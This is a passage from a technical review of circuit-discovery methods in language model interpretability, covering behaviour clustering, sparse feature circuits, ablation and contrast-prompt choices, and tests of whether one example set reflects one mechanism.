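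Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address the problem by allowing a token to belong to several groups. They follow how the loss on each sample changes during training and divide this change among many directions in the space of weights. Take two successive saved versions of the model. If $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss on sample $x$ in the earlier version, and $\Delta$ is the change in the weights between the two, the share of the loss change that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

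$$(g_x \cdot b)\,(\Delta \cdot b)$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how sensitive the loss is to movement along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights that way. Kangaslahti and colleagues then cluster the samples separately for each direction, with an algorithm that can also leave outliers ungrouped.

They tested this on a model that adds three-digit numbers. Clusters of ordinary loss curves reflected only the digit's position in the answer, while clusters of the divided loss also recovered the skill of carrying. This is a good sign, because predicting a digit can require both kinds of information. But the method needs versions of the model saved throughout training, which outside researchers often can't get, and it produces groups of examples rather than circuits.

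### From raw text to thousands of circuits

Michaud and colleagues warned that their clusters would not explain how the model makes its predictions, and offered them as examples for others to study. Marks and colleagues, including Michaud, studied such clusters on a large scale in their work on sparse feature circuits. They built a nearly automatic pipeline that takes text from The Pile and produces thousands of circuits for Pythia-70M.

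The pipeline begins with a similar filter. The model's loss on a token had to be below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment (a probability above 90% or 74%). Marks and colleagues also excluded a token if it had followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. This rule against induction is stricter than the original one, which excluded a token only if it completed a three-token sequence that had appeared earlier.

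They then tried several ways of representing what the model does on each sample:

| What the researchers compare | Number of samples | Clustering method |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the model's components | 8,192 | spectral |
| Activations of SAE features | 8,192 | spectral |
| Estimated indirect effects of the components | 8,192 | spectral |
| Estimated indirect effects of SAE features | 8,192 | spectral |
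| Gradients with respect to the weights | 100,000 | k-means |

Spectral clustering requires a similarity for every pair of samples, which means about 67 million similarities for 8,192 samples and 10 billion for 100,000. Marks and colleagues considered the larger number intractable, so they clustered the gradients with k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. They first compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers, each computed by adding and subtracting a random selection of the gradient's entries.

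For spectral clustering, they chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters drawing on more than one context. This favours small clusters, since two contexts are enough for a cluster to count, so some of the resulting "behaviours" may rest on very few examples.

For each cluster, Marks and colleagues took the negative log-probability of the correct next token as the metric and estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change it. They added up a feature's effects over all positions in a text, averaged over the examples in the cluster, and kept the features and SAE error terms whose effects exceeded a threshold. They selected edges in much the same way. The agreement sentences follow a template, so they could treat the same feature at two positions in those sentences as two nodes. In a cluster circuit, each feature is a single node, so the circuit doesn't record where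 in the text the feature mattered.

Two of the clustering variants group samples by indirect effects, which the circuit search also uses. If the same few features have large effects throughout a cluster, its average circuit will tend to be compact. This may be a sensible way to find behaviours, but it favours samples that share important features, so a compact circuit is weaker evidence that the model's computation is generally simple. The concern about selection therefore applies to these clustering methods as much as to a person choosing behaviours by hand.

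### Successor numbers and the word "to"

Marks and colleagues present two of their clusters in detail. Cluster 382 contains sequences that the model has to continue. For example, if a list of instructions is labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", and is followed by another "Step", the next token should be "4".

In the circuit for this cluster, early features detect particular number tokens such as "3". Later features respond to the same number in other forms, including "iii" and "Three". Some attention features in layer 3 are general succession features, which promote the next item for many numbers and letters. Others perform what Marks and colleagues call narrow induction. One of these detects when a string that was earlier followed by "3" appears again. It retrieves information about the "3" and, together with a succession feature, leads the model to predict "4".

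A list that has reached 7 requires a different narrow feature. The cluster's circuit combines general succession with several mechanisms that each serve a particular number, although the cluster looks like one skill, counting upwards. Induction also plays a part, because the filter that Marks and colleagues used against it removed only tokens that the model could copy exactly. The "4" passed this filter because "Step" had never preceded "4" in the list.

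Cluster 475 contains sentences in which the next word is "to" before a verb, such as "are asked to" and "would like Britain to". Pythia-70M predicts this word in two ways, although the cluster seems even more uniform than the first because the answer is always the same. One set of features detects verbs, participles and adjectives that can come directly before the infinitive, as in "They were excited to". Another detects an object that stands in between, as in "They asked us to". Both sets influence the output in layer 5 without fully merging.

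This result is useful because it shows that a circuit can reveal differences that a reader of the examples would miss. It also shows a problem with averaging effects over the whole cluster, as the procedure that produced the circuit does. If half the examples depended on one feature with an effect of 0.4, and the other half on a different feature with the same effect, each feature would average 0.2. That is below the threshold of 0.25 used for cluster 475, so the search would discard both. The features in the real circuit must have been strong or common enough to pass the threshold, but others may have been discarded.

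### The evidence for these circuits

Marks and colleagues say that the clusters generally expose interesting behaviours and that the circuits can provide useful insights. But they call evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem", and they report no faithfulness or completeness score for any cluster. Their scores come from four kinds of subject-verb agreement, tested on contrasting pairs of sentences that people had designed. The 2025 version added results for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, in which about 500 nodes explained most of the performance on agreement, but the cluster experiments still used only Pythia-70M. The paper's other quantitative test, removing a gender bias from a classifier, also used a task that people had defined.

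We can infer little about the cluster circuits from the agreement scores. For agreement, Marks and colleagues could compare two forms of a verb and change only the number of the subject. Even with that control, a circuit small enough to label by hand could be very incomplete. The circuit they labelled for sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girl that the teacher sees", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They had also left the earliest part of the model out of the test, because features there tend to respond to specific words that did not recur in the test sentences. The paper does not show whether the labelled circuits for clusters 382 and 475 are better or worse than this one.

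The two clusters are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Marks and colleagues chose to present these two and published thousands of others online with unlabelled circuits. Other researchers had already studied succession and induction thoroughly, using data people had assembled for the purpose. The pipeline found both without such data, which counts in its favour, but rediscovering familiar mechanisms is a much easier test than correctly explaining an unfamiliar one.

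Some later work has reused the circuit search without the clustering. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) adapted it to study how Gemma-1 2B, which has 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, infers a task from examples in its prompt. They found features that detect the task and others that help carry it out. Their results support the claim that the search can scale, although *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports significant difficulties with models larger than Gemma 2 2B.

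*Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses gradients with respect to the weights, but it assumes that its examples belong to one group, whereas Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find the groups. It takes paraphrases of prompts for a known task, extracts the directions that their gradients share, and uses these directions to rank the attention heads and parts of the MLP blocks that may belong to the circuit.

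Both studies begin with a behaviour that a person defined, whereas the sentences in cluster 475 came from ordinary documents and were grouped because Pythia-70M processed them similarly. These sentences have no contrast prompts in which "to" would be the wrong word.

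## Building a circuit when there is no contrast prompt

For subject-verb agreement, researchers can pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", which differ only in grammatical number. Marks and colleagues measure how much log P(are) − log P(is) changes when they swap a feature's value between the two prompts. The sentences in cluster 475 have no contrast prompts of this kind.

For a single input $x$ followed by the token $y$, the indirect effect of a feature becomes the effect of setting its activation $a$ to zero:

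$$IE = m(x \mid do(a = 0)) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

### Two questions about "The teacher"

A toy model shows how much this changes the question. Suppose only two features affect the next token after "The teacher" or "The teachers". A number feature adds 1 to the logit of "is" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "are" after "The teacher", and does the reverse after "The teachers". A verb feature adds 3 to both logits after either prompt, because a verb is likely to come next. All other tokens are treated as one token with a logit of 2. After "The teacher", the logits of "is" and "are" are then 4 and 2, and "is" has a probability of 79%.

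| Feature | Effect of inserting its value from "The teachers" on log P(are) − log P(is) | Effect of setting it to zero on −log P(is) |
|---|---|---|
| Number | +4 | +0.62 |
| Verb | 0 | +1.11 |

The pair of prompts identifies only the number feature, because the verb feature has the same value on both. Zero ablation identifies both features and ranks the verb feature first. In a real model, it would also identify features that track the language of the text, the structure of the sentence and anything else the model needs to produce a sensible word there.

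Zero ablation can be a suitable choice. For indirect objects, a circuit found this way would also explain why GPT-2 small predicts a name at all. But for someone who wants to know how the model handles grammatical number, most of the resulting circuit would be irrelevant.

The metric can exclude some of the features that the second prompt would exclude. If a researcher sets the verb feature to zero but still measures log P(are) − log P(is), the effect is 0, because both log probabilities fall by the same amount. One relevant wrong answer is therefore enough to exclude the verb feature in this toy example, but a cluster supplies neither a wrong answer nor a second prompt.

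The best evidence that circuits built from single inputs are useful comes from Marks and colleagues, who removed a gender bias from a classifier. They used zero ablation to find a circuit of 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to a person's profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. But the classifier had only two possible answers, professor and nurse, so the negative log-probability of one depended only on the difference between the two logits. The metric therefore had a contrast built in. When the same metric is used for a next token, it compares that token with the whole vocabulary.

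### How much the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues tested how much the ablation matters for the published circuits for indirect objects, docstrings and athletes' sports, along with two Tracr models. They list six choices that define an ablation:

- the units of the graph
- whether to replace a unit's whole output or only what it sends along one edge
- the replacement value
- the token positions
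- whether to destroy the signal on the original prompt or restore it on the contrast prompt
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit came from mean-ablating whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, while still respecting the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating whole heads with values from other prompts instead of means lowered the score. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in their circuit if they had seen some of these scores, and might have included different edges.

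The circuit for athletes' sports shows that a replacement value can add information as well as remove it. There are three possible sports, so a model that has lost all information about the athlete should be right about a third of the time. The model scored about that when the researchers mean-ablated everything. When they used values from contrast prompts instead, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because every contrast prompt named an athlete from a different sport and the inserted values favoured that sport. The original researchers only wanted to find where the model recalls facts, so this result does not refute them.

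One of the Tracr models is the clearest case because its true algorithm is known. It reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and by this test the edge is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation gives the opposite result because it destroys the position information.

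ACDC had seemed to do poorly on the Tracr models when it used contrast values, but Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the edges that zero ablation requires. Miller and colleagues compared it with the edges that contrast values require, and found that ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For indirect objects, they recommend zero ablation if researchers want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted.

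### Nobody has chosen the contrast for a cluster

Researchers can follow that advice when they know what they want to explain, but with a cluster they don't. In "They asked us to", they might ask why the model predicts "to" rather than "about", or rather than a full stop. In the list of steps, they might ask why it predicts "4" rather than "5", or rather than a letter. These questions may have different circuits, and the examples in the cluster are compatible with all of them. Zero ablation avoids the choice by including everything the model needs to predict "to", so a cluster's circuit can be correct and still consist mostly of parts that also matter for predicting many other words.

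*CircuitSteer* (2026), which finds circuits and uses them to steer a model's behaviour, tested how much the choice of contrast prompts matters. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, it kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts. For toxic text, using unrelated web text as the contrast produced a very different circuit. Of all the edges in either circuit, only 7% were in both. The steering vectors built from the two circuits were still fairly similar, and so were their effects. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the target prompts were multiple-choice questions, and contrast text without that format produced no steering effect.

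*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from comparing four kinds of contrast input for ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, on the task of detecting repeated segments. The choice of input affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism. But all four were used to study a task chosen in advance, whereas with a cluster we are unsure what the task is.

Mean ablation needs no prompt pairs, but averaging over a cluster can preserve the behaviour we want to remove. Just as an average over indirect-object sentences would keep the signal of a repeated name, an average over cluster 475 may well keep whatever makes the model predict "to". The empty circuit could then predict "to" nearly as well as the full model, leaving almost nothing for the circuit to explain and bringing the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero. An average over ordinary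 text would probably work better. We could then study what distinguishes these contexts from ordinary text, which is a reasonable question to ask about an automatically found behaviour.

### Choosing a better value than zero

Setting an activation to zero can do damage unrelated to the information the activation carried. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Only the effect of deletion shows how much that part of the model matters, because spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

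To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that harms the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid do(A = a)),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the part, $D$ is the set of inputs, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the outputs of the altered and original models. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. The remaining difference in outputs is a better estimate of how much the model depends on the part.

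Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP block, it did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. They also ranked the parts by importance under each method and compared these rankings with the one from contrast prompts. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation, so optimal ablation comes close to the contrast-prompt ranking without needing contrast prompts. Mueller and colleagues have also used optimal ablation in circuit searches, where they learned the constants in advance and used them in place of the contrast values.

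The 11.1% figure probably overstates the problem for feature circuits. Zero is an unusual output for an attention head, but an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. Setting one feature to zero is therefore less likely to put the model in an unusual state, though setting thousands to zero at once still might.

Optimal ablation has the same problem as mean ablation. If every example continues with "to", the least harmful constant for a late part of the model may be one that always promotes "to", which would make that part look unimportant. The method seems better suited to clusters like 382, where the right number varies. Small clusters are also difficult, because a constant fitted to a few examples may not suit any others.

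### Errors in the estimates

A cluster circuit also depends on approximations that have little to do with the missing contrast. Marks and colleagues found that the plain gradient score was mostly accurate for SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients significantly improved these estimates. However, they checked this on 30 agreement sentences, and zero ablation may be harder to estimate. Many features have nearly the same value on both prompts of a pair, so there is little change to approximate, whereas zero ablation on a single input sets every active feature to zero. A linear estimate tends to get less accurate as the change gets larger.

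The SAEs introduce another error. Marks and colleagues say that their SAEs leave 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, but the model may depend heavily on that missing part. In the residual stream after layer 2, the SAE explained 96% of the variance, yet replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the model's average loss by 0.55. For comparison, a token could enter a cluster only if the model's loss on it was below 0.1 or 0.3. The 0.55 increase is an average over ordinary text and could be smaller for such easy tokens.

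Keeping the error terms as nodes prevents this loss from affecting the circuit's score, but nobody can give such a node a useful label. In the agreement circuits, leaving out the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A cluster circuit that relied as heavily on error nodes could contain the right nodes and still be impossible to interpret in part.

### Lining up different texts

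The remaining approximation is to add up each feature's effects over all token positions in a text. The cluster experiments do this because the third word of one web page doesn't correspond to the third word of another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this can mislead. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, even though its effect is large at both. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

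They measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they kept the method and changed only the sample of sentences. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

If a researcher plans to remove a feature everywhere in the text, the sum of its effects across positions is a fair first estimate of the total effect, even when some of those effects cancel. The sum is misleading when the aim is to describe the mechanism, because cancellation can hide a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another, and that feature is part of the computation.

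Haklay and colleagues align texts of different lengths using a schema, which divides every text into the same sequence of labelled spans. In the greater-than task, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another could both be labelled as the subject, even though one is longer. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and then averages the totals across examples, so the circuit can include an edge in one span and leave it out of another.

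A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema. It proposes three versions from different samples of the data, merges them and assigns the tokens in each example to spans. Claude also receives a mask marking the tokens that most influence the model under study, according to that model's gradients. The mask helped Claude split the starting year into two spans, one for the first two digits and one for the last two, as a human had done. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span.

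They tested the method on indirect objects, greater-than and gender bias in pronouns, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer edges. Schemas written with the mask gave circuits about as faithful as human schemas did, with slightly better results for indirect objects in Llama-3-8B.

Schemas solve the alignment problem well for texts that share a structure, but the texts in a cluster often won't. A schema needs the same spans in the same order in every example. Cluster 475 contains both "are asked to" and "would like Britain to", and only the second has an object before "to". The text before these phrases can also be about anything. A schema might cover the last few words and treat the rest as one long span, which would at least separate the words nearest the prediction.

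### Generating the contrast automatically

Software can also write contrast prompts. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of ready-made pairs as the practical obstacle that has largely limited circuit searches to standard tasks. Their library creates pairs by editing a user's own examples. It can swap a name for another of the same type, swap a content word for another with the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. By default, when it can check the tokens, it discards pairs whose two prompts differ in length. It can also report how much the edits change the model's behaviour.

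Swapping a word in "They asked us" might produce "They saw us", a useful contrast for studying the verb because "to" is much less likely to follow. Changing "us" to "them" would reveal little, since "to" would remain just as likely. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, filters out such unhelpful prompts. It generates candidates by rule and keeps those for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For a cluster, a similar filter could keep the edits that make "to" much less likely.

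Other recent methods still rely on knowing the task. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates and checks its prompt pairs automatically, but for synthetic problems that a program generates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also needs a partner for every prompt, which it makes with a small edit designed for each task.

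*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) avoids edited text by adding random noise to the encoding of the input. It measures the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. This gives every input a wrong answer for comparison, which would exclude the verb feature in the toy model. In a real model, however, the most likely alternative to "is" after "The teacher" may be "was", and the circuit would then be about tense instead of number. Noise can also push the model into states it doesn't normally reach, as Miller and colleagues point out.

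Seth and colleagues include two search methods that need no contrast. One of them, IBCircuit, learns which parts of the model it can remove while preserving performance on the original inputs. This removes the need to write pairs, but if performance is measured by how well the model predicts "to" against the whole vocabulary, the circuit again has to include everything that the prediction needs.

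Generating contrast prompts automatically would narrow what a circuit explains, but the result would depend on the editing rule. The rule might change the adjective in "They were excited to" and the object in "They asked us to". A circuit averaged over the cluster would then combine explanations of how the model responds to two different kinds of change.

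## Whether one group of examples has one mechanism

Most circuit searches average each edge's attribution score over a set of examples and keep the edges with the highest averages. The result describes a mechanism only if the model processes all the examples in the same way, which the procedure doesn't check. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

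### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

The researchers began by deliberately breaking the assumption that one group of examples has one mechanism, mixing different tasks in the same group. One task was addition ("10 + 50 ="). Another was entity binding, in which a model must track which things belong together. For example, a prompt might state that the cup is in box D and the hat is in box C, and end with "Box D contains the".

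Using integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they built one circuit from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 300 of each. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts for each task:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
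| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition, so the model probably does the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit built for that task alone. The rise from 0.60 to 0.70 may be noise, which Rai and colleagues put at 9 to 13 points for entity binding in this model. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that addition and entity binding share a mechanism.

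The mixed circuit does well because it contains parts of both specialised circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Faithfulness can't reveal the mixture, because if one task needs edges A and the other needs edges B, a circuit containing A and B can be faithful on both tasks. The circuit has plenty of room for both sets, since 5% of the roughly one million edges in Llama's graph is about 50,000. Scoring the mixed circuit on each task separately doesn't help either, as the table shows. The difference appears only when researchers build a circuit for each task and test it on the other, which requires knowing where to divide the examples.

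The effect is fairly robust. Using integrated gradients, Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. On GPT-2 small, a circuit built from a mixture of indirect-object and repeated-sequence prompts scored 0.63 on both tasks, even though the circuit for repeated sequences alone scored −0.47 on indirect objects. Ablating every edge instead of using gradients gave a similar result for that pair. Even when indirect objects made up only 30% of the prompts, the circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit built for indirect objects alone.

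The plain gradient score reproduced the pattern in seven of nine cases. One exception was addition and entity binding on Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging favoured one mechanism and mostly lost the other. Rai and colleagues therefore claim that a search can combine mechanisms without the faithfulness score showing it, but not that it always will.

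### Variants of the same task

Researchers are unlikely to mix addition and box prompts by accident, but they could easily build a dataset that looks uniform to a person even though the model processes its examples differently. To test whether this happens, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the phrasing or the kind of names. In one variant of the indirect-object task, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace Mary and John. In eight variants of entity binding, the prompt lists eight boxes, and the question is about the first box in one variant, the second in another, and so on.

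They built a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants that differed in one respect. The shortfall of the circuit from variant $i$ on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on the test prompts $D$. Transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To estimate the floor, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much the score of a variant's own circuit varied. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a pair of variants once for each model they tested it on:

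| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, and many of those reuse the same few circuits, so the total is weak evidence about tasks in general. For repeated sequences, every pair transferred.

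The drop is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the circuit for questions about the first box scores only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93 on those questions. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) A researcher who tested only questions about the first box would get a circuit that misses most of what the model does for the last one.

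In the other direction, the eighth box's circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first box. The test counts this as a success because it penalises only shortfalls. But if the aim is to find every part that affects the behaviour, 1.22 is also an error. The circuit for lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, which the test also counts as successful transfer.

One-way transfer is hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. Another possibility is that the search found a worse circuit for one of the variants. In Qwen, the circuit for lists whose items end in full stops scores only 0.45 on its own prompts, while the circuit for lists with commas scores 1.07 on those same prompts. This pair counts as one-way transfer, but the change in punctuation probably doesn't involve a second mechanism. For addition,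 where the noise is small, two of the five pairs count as one-way even though no circuit fell more than about 3 points short.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence, because a difference in quality between two circuits can't explain why each does worse on the other's prompts. Three of them come from replacing names with letters in the indirect-object task, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on letters, while the circuit for letters scores 0.83. On names, the circuit for letters scores 0.60 and the circuit for names scores 0.73. Other pairs are marginal. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for the eighth box scores 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit, a shortfall just above the noise floor.

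The floor is probably too low as well. It is calculated by resampling only the test prompts, with the circuit held fixed, so it doesn't account for how much the circuit would change if the researchers had built it from other prompts, which might be a lot. When Rai and colleagues split a single variant in half and built a circuit from each half, only 58% of the edges in either circuit were in both. The median is 54% for pairs of variants that transfer both ways and 45% for pairs that transfer neither way.

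### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much we can infer from such differences in structure. The study varied word frequency, which should hardly matter, in an induction task made of random words, where "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". It used four bands of vocabulary, grouped by how often each word occurs in the training data, and a control condition that drew on all four. Three runs of ACDC for each condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

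In Pythia-1.4B, only 15% of the edges appear in all five conditions. Circuits for the two bands of rarer words reach 92% accuracy on the two bands of more common words, while circuits for the common words reach only 72% on the rarer ones. At first sight, these results suggest that the models have special circuitry for rare words, and the difference in accuracy closely resembles the one-way transfer between variants of a task.

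Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that appear in only one condition do anything special for that condition. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added those specific to condition $b$, and compared the gains in accuracy:

$$TE(b) = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on condition } b}$$

Edges "specific" to rare words raised accuracy on common words almost as much as on rare ones. The average ratio of the gain elsewhere to the gain on rare words ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. A ratio of 0.25, such as a gain of 10 points elsewhere and 40 on rare words, would have suggested real specialisation. The specific edges were useful, since the same number of random edges added very little, but only 1–2% of them were stable when ACDC ran again on new samples from the same band. The edges shared by most conditions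 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

The likely explanation is that the model has several interchangeable routes. ACDC has to keep some and delete others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization". The circuits for rare words transfer better because they are larger.

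A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have detected a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the method that had produced the negative result then found differences in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task, except that circuits for rare words no longer transferred better.

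They also found that a lenient test can make almost any circuit look good. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit uses at least one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that ACDC selected. A circuit might therefore seem to transfer because of edges that aren't part of it.

These findings make low overlap very weak evidence for separate mechanisms, but they don't account for the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found. Those circuits all had the same number of edges, so differences in size can't have caused the failures. Replacing common words with rare ones is also a much milder change than asking about a different box. It seems that some changes to a prompt alter the mechanism and others don't, and that we can't tell which from a list of edges.

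### Sorting examples before the search

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, the natural remedy is to separate the examples before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose to do this as follows:

1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Write 1 for these edges and 0 for the rest.
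3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which preserves as much of the variation between examples as it can.
4. Group the examples with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

For example, suppose a model had four edges with absolute scores of 0.60, 0.30, 0.095 and 0.005 on some prompt. The first three make up 99.5% of the total, so the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. Two prompts that depend on the same edges get the same list even if the effect sizes differ.

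The method worked very well on mixtures of different tasks. A statistical rule gave seven groups for GPT-2 small, seven for Qwen and eleven for Llama, and every group contained examples of only one task. On GPT-2 small, the circuits for groups of repeated sequences had high faithfulness on repeated sequences and close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, while the indirect-object circuits showed the reverse. When the researchers split the same examples at random, each group contained both tasks and its circuit was faithful to both.

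This is an easy test, because the tasks also look different. Sorting the prompts by vocabulary would probably separate them too, but Rai and colleagues compare their groups only with random ones. Some evidence suggests that the method responds to more than appearance, since it put entity-binding prompts with commas and those with full stops into the same groups in equal numbers.

Variants of one task were harder to separate. The statistical rule produced far too many groups, typically ten where there were two or three variants, so the researchers gave the algorithm the true number. It then did well on the seven pairs of variants that fail to transfer in either direction. All the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples ended up in groups dominated by one of the two variants, compared with 50% for random assignment.

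The circuits built from these groups gave weaker results. The same kind of score defines the groups and selects the edges, so the circuits are likely to differ in structure whatever the model is doing. The useful evidence is therefore their performance on new prompts. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this. Random splits showed a boundary in two of the seven, so the groups had only a modest advantage. For the other 129 pairs, the groups showed no consistent improvement over random splits. Rai and colleagues therefore treat a group as a hypothesis about a mechanism that still needs testing.

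### Different signals along the same edge

A list of edges also omits the signals that pass along them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt and record the signals as well as the edges. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and no contrast prompt.

It starts from the way an attention head decides where to look. When a head at token $d$ considers an earlier token $s$, it computes a score that can be written as a sum:

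$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ is a matrix that depends only on the head's weights. The sum splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, with strengths $\sigma_k$. The residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so each component's contribution along each direction is a possible signal. ACC++ removes the most important signals one at a time until the head's attention weight on $s$ is low. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the attention heads that produced them.

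Franco and colleagues applied this to indirect-object sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording. The same task therefore seems to divide differently in different models, and a person writing the dataset could hardly have known these divisions in advance.

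GPT-2 small uses the same attention head to copy the right name to the output in both groups, but the head receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. This can't work when the right name comes first, so the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

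The grouping experiment by Rai and colleagues gave partly similar results. Their algorithm also separated the sentences roughly by name order in GPT-2 small, but it grouped both orders together in Qwen and Llama. Their transfer test showed less of a difference. The circuit from sentences where the correct name comes second scored 0.55 on sentences where it comes first, almost as high as the 0.59 scored by the circuit from those sentences. This makes sense if the two orders send different signals along many of the same edges, because keeping an edge preserves whatever signal it carries. Successful transfer between edge circuits therefore can't prove that the computation is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't test for specialised features inside a component.

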